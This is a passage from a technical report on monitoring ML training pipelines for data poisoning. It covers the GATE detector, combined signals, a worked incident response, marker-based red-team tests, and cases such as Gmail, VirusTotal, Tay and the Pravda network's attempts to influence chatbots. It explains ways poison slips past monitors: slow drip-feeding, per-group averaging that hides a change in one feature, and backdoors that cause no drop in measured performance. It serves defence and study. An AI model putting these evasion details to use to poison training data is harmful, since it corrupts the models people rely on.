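In tests on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's pipelines, this method beat more than 20 alternatives on combined precision and recall. It typically needed only two or three checks per column, and it caught all three past incidents that engineers knew about. But Tu and colleagues assume that earlier batches are clean, and they tested no attacks. The 60 kinds of damage are ordinary faults, so they give the software no basis for choosing a check that would detect only poison.

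### GATE

GATE tries to reduce false alerts by grouping related features. Shankar and colleagues developed it at Meta, according to an earlier version of their paper, *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023). Engineers there had abandoned a previous validation tool because they had to tune its thresholds by hand.

GATE works in five steps:

1. Summarise each feature every day with six statistics: the share of values present, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein distance from the previous day.
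2. Convert each statistic into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its recent average.
3. Group features whose summaries rise and fall together, and average the sizes of their z-scores, ignoring the signs. Each day becomes a list of numbers, six for every group.
4. Measure the distance between today's list and the list for each earlier day, leaving out days known to be bad, and average the distances to the nearest ones.
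5. Raise an alert if this average is unusually large compared with past values.

Grouping related features prevents one fault from causing hundreds of alerts. For example, a video service might record separately whether somebody watched for one second, two seconds or five, and a single bug could break all three features. Comparing today's data with individual earlier days also prevents false alerts caused by weekly patterns.

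The researchers tested GATE on two datasets from 2022, each covering about a month and containing at least 20,000 features. They counted a day as bad if the model's loss or calibration error rose past a limit, or if users' click rate fell too far. They compared GATE with an earlier nearest-neighbour method under three versions of these limits, from loose to strict. The gains in the table are averages over the three versions.

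| | June to July | July to August |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad days, from loosest to strictest definition | 33%, 23%, 17% | 59%, 47%, 44% |
| Precision at 90% recall, relative to the earlier method | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Average precision over all thresholds, relative to the earlier method | 2.3 times | 0.9 times |

The gain in precision at 90% recall is large in the first month, which had fewer bad days and was more typical of the company's pipelines. But only about five days that month (17%) were bad, so reaching 90% recall means catching all five, and one false alarm would then lower precision from 100% to 83%. The researchers also needed to know which days were bad to find the threshold that gave 90% recall. A team using GATE live has to choose the threshold before it has that information.

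GATE also helped engineers find causes. In one case, a model with more than 10,000 features had performed badly for several days, and most of its features had at least one unusual statistic. The most unusual group contained many audio features, which pointed to a bug involving sound.

The study provides little evidence about poisoning because it included no attacks and its definition of a bad day depends on a drop in measured performance, which a backdoor need not cause. If GATE had detected a backdoor, the researchers could have counted the alert as false. Averaging within groups can also hide a change in one feature. If the z-scores are normally distributed, their average size on an ordinary day is about 0.8. In a group of 100 features, one feature 15 standard deviations from normal would raise that average only to 0.94. The z-scores also use a rolling baseline, which makes them weak against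 slow contamination.

Commercial tools may be tuned to even larger changes. Anomalo's *How to build a machine learning model for data quality monitoring* recommends aiming for issues that affect at least 1% of the data (10,000 rows in the running example), because alerting on smaller ones would flood users. It recommends explicit rules for smaller but important parts of the data.

Few monitoring systems have been tested even as thoroughly as GATE. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported tests in live production.

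### Combining weak signals

A new source, a jump in volume and a set of near-duplicates each have many innocent explanations, but all three together are more suspicious. A team can combine them using likelihood ratios. The ratio for a signal is the share of poisoned deliveries that show it divided by the share of clean deliveries that do, where a delivery is one source's rows for one day. If the signals are independent among both poisoned and clean deliveries, then

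odds of poison afterwards = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃.

The next table uses invented figures. Its last column takes account of the signals in the rows above.

| Signal | Poisoned deliveries | Clean deliveries | Ratio on its own | Ratio given the signals above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New source | 50% | 2% | 25 | 25 |
| Volume jump | 60% | 3% | 20 | 1.5 |
| Near-duplicates | 40% | 2% | 20 | 3 |

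Suppose one delivery in 10,000 is poisoned. Multiplying the three separate ratios gives 10,000, which raises the chance of poison to 50%. But this counts some evidence more than once. New sources often grow quickly, so perhaps half of clean new sources show a volume jump, compared with 75% of poisoned ones, which gives the jump a ratio of 1.5. And if a supplier accidentally sends the same rows twice, that one fault causes both a jump and duplicates. The correct combined ratio is 25 for the new source × 1.5 for the jump × 3 for the duplicates, or about 113, and the chance of poison is about 1.1%.

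The team can check for this mistake by counting how often the three signals occur together in its own records of clean deliveries. In this example, 200 sources would produce one such delivery about every 14 months if the signals were independent, but the correlations raise that to one every two or three days. Figures for poisoned deliveries are harder to get because most teams have never confirmed one, but planted tests can provide rough estimates. A simpler approach is to group signals that share a cause and count only the strongest in each group.

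Combining detectors can also make detection faster. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for forecasting demand in supply chains, combined several drift detectors and found 97.8% of changes after an average of 4.2 days. A detector based only on forecasting errors found 92% and took 12 days. The combined system's false-positive rate of 3.2% caused about one unnecessary retraining a month, which its developers considered acceptable. But a team worried about poisoning should not retrain automatically after an alert, because the new model might learn from the data that triggered the alert.

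### Working through one alert

Naveed and colleagues found that software usually handles detection and alerting, while people still do much of the investigation. If several alerts arrive at once, the team has to decide which to investigate first. Databricks' *Anomaly detection* describes a product that rates each anomaly from 1 to 4 by its effect on other tables and queries. This rating measures how much damage bad data could do, so a security team also needs to consider how likely the data is to be poisoned.

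Suppose a small source in the running example joined five weeks ago and normally sends 100 rows a day, with a standard deviation of 10. On Tuesday it sends 350, and about 240 of them are near-duplicates with the same label. The monitor raises an alert at 06:10, and the daily training job is due to start at 07:00.

The pipeline puts the automatic 07:00 training job on hold, and the model already in use continues to serve customers. A hold of a few hours does little harm and keeps the new rows from reaching a model during the investigation.

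The team makes a read-only copy of the whole batch as it arrived, along with its hashes, the delivery logs and the version of the cleaning code. It quarantines all 350 rows from the source, including those that look ordinary, because nobody yet knows which are genuine.

**Finding the affected source.** The row counts already point to one source, but the same content may have arrived through others, so an analyst searches the other 199 sources and finds nothing similar. The analyst also checks whether the team's own software created the duplicates. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) describes using processing traces, which record the steps data has passed through, to follow a fault back to the process that caused it. Here, the traces show that the rows were already near-duplicates when they arrived.

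**The analyst rules out bugs and real events.** A repeated delivery would have reused the old record numbers, but these rows have new ones. There was no holiday or sales campaign. The analyst phones a known contact at the supplier, who finds only 102 of the day's rows in the company's own system. Somebody else sent the other 248, probably with a stolen password. Most alerts would prove harmless at this step, and the team would release the genuine rows and restart training.

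The analyst searches five weeks of data for rows resembling the 248 and finds eight on each of the previous six days, too few to trigger the volume checks. The six models trained since last Wednesday, including the one now serving customers, are therefore suspect. If each day's model starts from the previous day's parameters, a later model can inherit a backdoor even if its own batch is clean. The team puts last Tuesday's model back into service.

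**Retraining from a known clean version** is possible only if the team has kept old versions of both its data and its models, as AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends. The team starts from last Tuesday's model and retrains on the seven later batches, leaving out every row from the compromised source because the search may have missed some poisoned rows. A more cautious team would go back to a model from before the source began contributing data.

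AWS also recommends comparing new models with earlier versions on the same test data before release. Ordinary test data will not expose a backdoor, so the team should also test both the suspect and the retrained models on inputs like the quarantined rows. If only the suspect models give strange answers, the retraining has probably worked.

The record of the decision should include what triggered the alert, what the evidence showed, which data and models were affected, and who approved the restart. It should also mark all seven days as poisoned, so that later volume baselines and GATE's comparisons exclude them. Over time, these records show how many alerts were real, which is the best basis for adjusting thresholds.

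### Blocking, quarantine or a warning

After an alert, a team can block the whole batch, quarantine only the suspicious part, or let training continue and warn somebody. The best choice depends on how likely the data is to be poisoned and how much harm each mistake would do.

Suppose missing the poison would cost $100,000 and the chance of poison is 1.1%, as in the example of combined signals. Checking a warning costs $50, but people read only half of warnings in time. Quarantining one source costs $200 in work and lost data, and blocking the batch costs $5,000 because the model goes a day without an update. Assume that either quarantining or blocking would catch all the poison. The break-even column gives the chance of poison above which a response costs less than doing nothing.

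| Response | Cost of the response | Expected total cost | Break-even chance of poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | $0 | $1,100 | – |
| Warn | $50 | $600 | 0.1% |
| Quarantine the source | $200 | $200 | 0.2% |
| Block the batch | $5,000 | $5,000 | 5% |

Quarantine is the best choice here, but it requires knowing which rows to hold back. Narrow checks help identify them. Uber's *D3 an automated system to detect data drifts* notes that data problems generally start in one city or a newly released version of the app, so the company monitors these separately. If an alert shows only that the whole batch has drifted, the team has to choose between blocking and warning until it finds the cause.

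Blocking makes more sense for teams that train rarely. If a team fine-tunes a model twice a year, a day's delay might cost $100, and blocking would be worthwhile at a 0.1% chance that the data is poisoned. A recommendation service that depends on fresh data loses more by waiting. Shankar and colleagues warn that when false alerts block retraining, such a service soon has an outdated model.

*MOSS* (2026), a monitor for search and recommendation systems, takes the most permissive approach. Its drift checks send warnings but never stop a run, and they send no warnings until they have at least three days of history. This works for gradual losses of quality, which engineers can correct later, but less well for poisoning, because the model may have learned from the poisoned data before anyone reads the warning.

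### Losing rare and minority data

False flags also remove legitimate data, and some groups lose more of it than others. Suppose 2% of the rows in the running example come from a small region where people shop differently. An outlier detector wrongly flags 15% of that region's rows and 0.7% of all others. The overall rate is just under 1%, which looks acceptable, but the region's rows make up 30% of those flagged.

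If the team deletes every flagged row, the region loses 3,000 of its 20,000 rows, the ones least like the rest of the data. The model then has fewer examples of the region's habits to learn from. If the team also builds its next baseline from the rows that passed, the region will look even more unusual and lose more data in the next round. Text filters can do the same to dialects and rare languages.

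Legitimate data about rare events can also trigger alerts. The first examples of a new kind of fraud may look like outliers, come from a few accounts and resemble each other, just as poisoned rows might. Deleting them would remove the examples that a fraud model most needs. Quarantine avoids a permanent loss, but only if somebody reviews the rows. A team should set a deadline for each review, such as a week, and return the rows it clears to the training data.

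Reviewing only a sample can miss an attack. If an analyst checks 100 of the region's 3,000 flagged rows at random and finds no poison, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of them are poisoned. Nearly 90 rows could still be poisoned, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks sometimes succeeded with fewer. Checking all 3,000 rows at two minutes each would take 100 hours.

Teams should measure flag rates separately for each region, language and rare label. If one group's rate is much higher, the detector could compare its rows with a baseline from the same group. This reduces false flags, but a small group's baseline is less reliable, and looser limits make it easier for an attacker to hide poisoned rows in that group. Checks that don't depend on how unusual a row looks, such as verifying its source or counting repeated content, can protect the group's data without flagging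 rows just because they differ from the majority.

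## Testing the monitor and its record in real incidents

Most teams have never confirmed a poisoned batch, so they can't learn from their alert records how often the monitor would catch one. They can partly measure this by planting harmless examples and counting how many the monitor flags. Accounts of real attacks add some evidence, though most leave out the facts defenders most want to know.

### Planting harmless markers

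MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends regular exercises in which an authorised team imitates an attacker. The team should agree beforehand on the scope and when to stop, run destructive tests in an isolated environment, remove everything it planted and retest whatever it repairs.

A test of a data monitor can follow the same outline, with markers in place of poison. A marker is a harmless example that imitates a visible trace of poison, such as repetition or a burst of arrivals. In the running example, the markers could be ordinary purchases of exactly $137.41. In text, they could be sentences containing an invented phrase. The procedure has five steps:

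1. Copy the pipeline, including its thresholds and baselines, and make sure that nothing in the copy can reach the real training store.
2. Take a stored batch from a past day and add the markers.
3. List the markers' record numbers in a separate file that the detectors cannot read. If the rows themselves carried a "test" label, a schema check could catch them for a reason no attacker would provide.
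4. Run the batch through the copy on the usual schedule and note the time of every alert.
5. Delete the copy's data and any model it trained, then search the real store for the listed markers in case some escaped.

The team should vary the dose, the source, the concentration and the speed of arrival. The table lists five conditions for the running example, with the results expected from the calculations in earlier sections.

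| Markers | Placement | Arrival | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 added | One source of 100 rows | One day | The source's row count triggers an alert |
| 250 added | All 200 sources | One day | Counts and drift tests miss them |
| 2,500 added | All 200 sources | One day | A whole-batch drift test may catch them if their values are extreme |
| 250 added | One source of 100 rows | 5 a day for 50 days | CUSUM catches them after about 29 days |
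| 50 swapped for clean rows | One source of 100 rows | One day | The count misses them, but a drift test on that source may not |

Comparing results with predictions can expose mistakes in the setup. If testers add 250 rows to a source of 100 and see no alert, the check may be off, or its alerts may be going to a mailbox nobody reads.

An alert at 07:20 is too late if training starts at 07:00, so the team should record how often the warning came in time as well as how often it came at all. These two figures can differ completely when markers arrive slowly. If CUSUM raises an alarm on day 29, a team that retrains every day will already have trained 28 models on some of the markers. For slow tests, the number of markers that arrived before the alert, about 144 in this example, is more informative.

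Activation clustering and spectral signatures work only on a trained network. Testing them therefore requires training an isolated trial network on data that contains markers with a harmless association the network can learn.

### Ordinary faults, busy seasons and the final test

Some test batches should contain no markers. The team can replay unaltered data from December, public holidays and sales campaigns, when customers behave differently, and count any alerts as false alarms. Other batches should contain ordinary faults, such as a delivery sent twice, a renamed column or amounts in cents instead of dollars. Alerts about these faults are useful, but the team should count them separately from detected markers.

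Planting markers in the busy-season batches is also worthwhile. If the team has loosened a limit for the December rush, the monitor may miss an attack that month.

The people who tune the thresholds should not see the final test. They can practise on one set of markers while a colleague prepares another with different values, sources and dates. Otherwise, they may choose a setting that did well by luck. A setting that catches 90% of markers has a 4% chance of catching 30 out of 30. If the team tries 20 such settings and their results are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one catches all 30. Once the team has used the final test to make a repair, it needs a new test.

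Some tests should also surprise the analysts on duty, to show whether anyone reads the alert and acts on it. One manager has to know about the test and be able to stop it before somebody calls a supplier or withdraws a working model.

### What 30 detections out of 30 show

Suppose the monitor detects the markers in all 30 tests. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)³⁰. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

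(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

A monitor with a perfect score could therefore still miss about one attack in ten. For larger numbers of tests, this possible miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests, all successful | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the monitor misses one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15%. The same calculation applies to false alerts. A monitor that raises none in 90 clean days could still raise one on 3.3% of days, or about 12 a year.

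The tests have to be independent, so thirty markers in one batch that trigger a single alert count as one test. Splitting the 30 tests evenly across the five conditions above also weakens the result for each condition, because six successes out of six still allow a miss rate as high as 39%.

These limits assume that future attacks resemble a random draw from the tests, but attackers can choose their method. A monitor that catches everything in four conditions and nothing in the fifth has an average detection rate of 80%, yet an attacker who uses only the fifth will never be caught. The team should therefore report the detection rate in the worst condition beside the average. Even the worst-condition rate covers only the kinds of poison the markers imitated. A monitor that detected a repeated phrase thirty times may still miss correctly labelled images that an attacker has subtly altered.

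MITRE ATLAS recommends turning confirmed failures into regression tests that the team reruns whenever it changes the system. These tests catch old weaknesses that return, but someone still has to think of new weaknesses to test for.

### Gmail and VirusTotal

Real attacks have one advantage over planted tests, which is that the defender did not choose them. But published accounts of four well-known cases give only some of the information that a planted test would.

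| Case | What people altered or added | First sign | Who noticed | Did a model train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Spam reports | Not stated | Google | Not stated |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Malware samples | Unusual rise in one family | McAfee | Not stated |
| Tay, 2016 | Messages to a chatbot | Offensive replies | Not stated | Unclear |
| Pravda network | Web pages | Mass publication | Outside researchers | Not established |

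Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers were trying to change labels, so the records would have passed any schema check, but mass reporting should show up in counts by account or by label.

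Bursztein doesn't say whether such a count alerted Google, whether a filter trained on the false reports, or whether more spam got through as a result. Elsewhere in the article, he says that in 2017 an anomaly detector helped Google find people abusing its cloud service to mine cryptocurrency, because mining changed how their machines used resources over time. That case didn't involve training data, though.

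Bursztein recommends limiting how much each user can contribute to the training data. If 200 accounts each submitted 1,000 false reports, a limit of ten per account would cut the total from 200,000 to 2,000. Attackers can respond by using more accounts, and he notes that limits on other kinds of abuse have helped create a black market in accounts. His other two defences are checks on a newly trained classifier before its release. The team compares it with the old one on the same traffic, and tests that it correctly classifies a "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages. These checks are better at catching attacks that reduce a spam filter's overall accuracy than at catching backdoors.

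VirusTotal is a service where people submit suspicious files, which security companies use in their research. According to MITRE ATLAS, the investigation in the VirusTotal case began when researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks files for payment. They found that somebody had submitted many samples within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, code that was between 74% and 98% similar, and the same compile time, which is the recorded moment when source code became a program. The researchers concluded that somebody had used a tool to generate variants of a single file. Some variants did not run but still received the family's label.

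Of the four cases, this one most closely matches the checks a data monitor would use. The volume for one label rose, and a search for near-duplicates then showed why. Exact file hashes would not have linked these altered copies. The submitter made the investigation easier by sending the files quickly and leaving the compile time unchanged.

The evidence that this was an attack on a model is much weaker. ATLAS classifies it as an incident but gives no references, lists the attacker as unknown and dates it only to 2020. The entry also omits the number of samples and whether any classifier trained on them. The submitter may have wanted to corrupt malware detectors, but could also have been checking whether the variants evaded them. The case shows that a volume signal can start a useful investigation, but it provides no detection rate and does not confirm that any model was harmed.

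### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter in March 2016. Users bombarded it with abuse, it began posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. MITRE ATLAS classifies the incident as poisoning because conversations could directly influence Tay through machine learning.

Accounts from the time are less clear about how it happened. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), users reportedly produced some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, while others were Tay's own. Repeating a sentence on request requires no training. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not disclose exactly what the vulnerability was. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a company spokesperson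 who described users abusing Tay's "commenting skills".

Tay is therefore good evidence of coordinated manipulation but uncertain evidence of data poisoning, because nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many of its offensive replies came from something it had learned. Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, but that figure does not show how many abusive messages it took to change Tay's behaviour.

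The visible warning came from Tay's public replies, and these accounts mention no check on incoming conversations. If Tay did learn from conversations within hours, a daily batch check would have come too late. A system that learns that quickly needs either a delay before it learns or a check on each message.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that many researchers suspect of trying to influence language models. People often conflate three claims about it: that it publishes huge amounts of material, that models have learned from this material, and that chatbots find the material through live web searches.

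There is strong evidence that the Pravda network publishes on a mass scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites in the network, which mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, puts the network's output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The material has also spread to Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Researchers infer the network's purpose from this behaviour. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the team that named the tactic "LLM grooming" writes of a "potential intent"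 to influence chatbots.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive contained 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Counting pages by website would have made this thousandfold increase obvious, even though 40,000 articles would be only 0.002% of a typical monthly release of two billion pages.

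Appearing in the archive does not mean that a model trained on the pages, because developers filter them first. DFRLab therefore gave a large open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, the beginnings of known articles and checked whether it continued them word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so the researchers could not properly test those. They tested other propaganda and related material instead:

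| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian state media article on laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Sites of Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Pages with no article text | No |
| A Chinese broadcaster's press release on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost word for word |

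Glassbridge's articles were missing because they load through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run. The results for the two Russian sources suggest that the number of archived pages is a poor guide to what a model learns. Copies of a single text may affect a model more than thousands of different pages. The model may also have encountered the reproduced texts elsewhere on the web. Its ability to complete an article from the opening does not show that it would repeat the article's claims when asked a question.

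DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". That is reasonable if "compromised" means that the data contained propaganda, but the tests do not show that the Pravda network changed any model. The researchers also cite Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents, but that result was for a backdoor that produces gibberish. It does not establish how many articles would change a model's answers about Ukraine.

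In a separate search for Pravda material, described in *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi found 21,998 matching documents in the high-quality part of NVIDIA's filtered Nemotron dataset and 6,920 in the low-quality part. These figures are doubtful. His Common Crawl matches go back to 2013, and about two-thirds are in Ukrainian or Slovak, which both have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names. His list may therefore have included legitimate journalism, which would also explain why a quality filter rated so many of the pages highly. He estimated that only about 2.68% of the matching Common Crawl documents were hardcore propaganda. If the same share applied to the high-quality Nemotron matches, about 590 of them would be hardcore propaganda.

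In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise that report for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. They tested four chatbots with live search on 13 questions, asking each question four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

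All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, while the three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little, and that there is little evidence of deliberate grooming. But a data void and deliberate grooming can both be involved, because a propagandist can deliberately fill a gap that reliable sources have left. The researchers also acknowledge that somebody can create a data void artificially.

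The study also can't show whether training data played a part. At least 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link, and they could have come from training, other websites or ordinary error. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, although nearly all the Pravda citations were in Copilot's answers. The 416 answers are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from only 13 questions.

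An operator can block a website from a model's live searches at once, but removing what the model has already learned may require retraining. *TildeOpen LLM* describes filtering data before training. The developers appear to have excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and they also filtered Russian-language pages by topic. A blocklist works only after somebody has identified the source. Outside researchers identified the Pravda network by studying its websites, and none of these accounts attributes the discovery to a training pipeline's own alarm.

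### Why the public record is biased

Attacks that nobody notices never enter the record. Suppose attackers poison 100 datasets, ten victims notice, and two of those victims publish what happened. The record will contain two attacks, both detected, although the true detection rate was 10%. The attacks people notice are also likely to be the clumsy ones, such as mass reports or hundreds of similar files, so we learn little from them about slow or well-disguised poisoning.

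Companies also have good reasons not to disclose poisoning attempts. If quarantine works, customers notice nothing and the company has nothing to explain. A detailed account could help the next attacker. Bursztein advises defenders to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and mentions "secret techniques" in Gmail's defences without describing them. Some of the best evidence about monitoring may therefore be in private alert records.

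Laboratory demonstrations can make the public record of real incidents look larger than it is. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists four "prominent real-world" cases. Two are Tay and the Pravda network. The others are the research by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and LAION and a study of dosing for warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. But the Carlini research altered neither Wikipedia nor LAION. Demonstrations like these show that an attack could work, but not how often attackers try it or how often defenders notice.

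MITRE ATLAS is more careful and labels each case an "incident" or an "exercise". The split-view attack by Carlini and colleagues, for example, is an exercise. But an incident label does not mean that anyone poisoned a model. In one incident, an outside researcher got into a code repository at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. According to the entry, an attacker with access to training data could have altered the company's model, but it records no such change.

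Publicity can also make attacks seem more effective than they are. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. A count of websites or articles is weak evidence that a model changed.

Companies could improve the record without revealing their thresholds. After a suitable delay, they could publish the dose, the kind of check that raised the alert, how many days the poison had been arriving and whether a model had trained on it. Publishing the number of false alerts over the same period would help other teams judge whether to copy the check.
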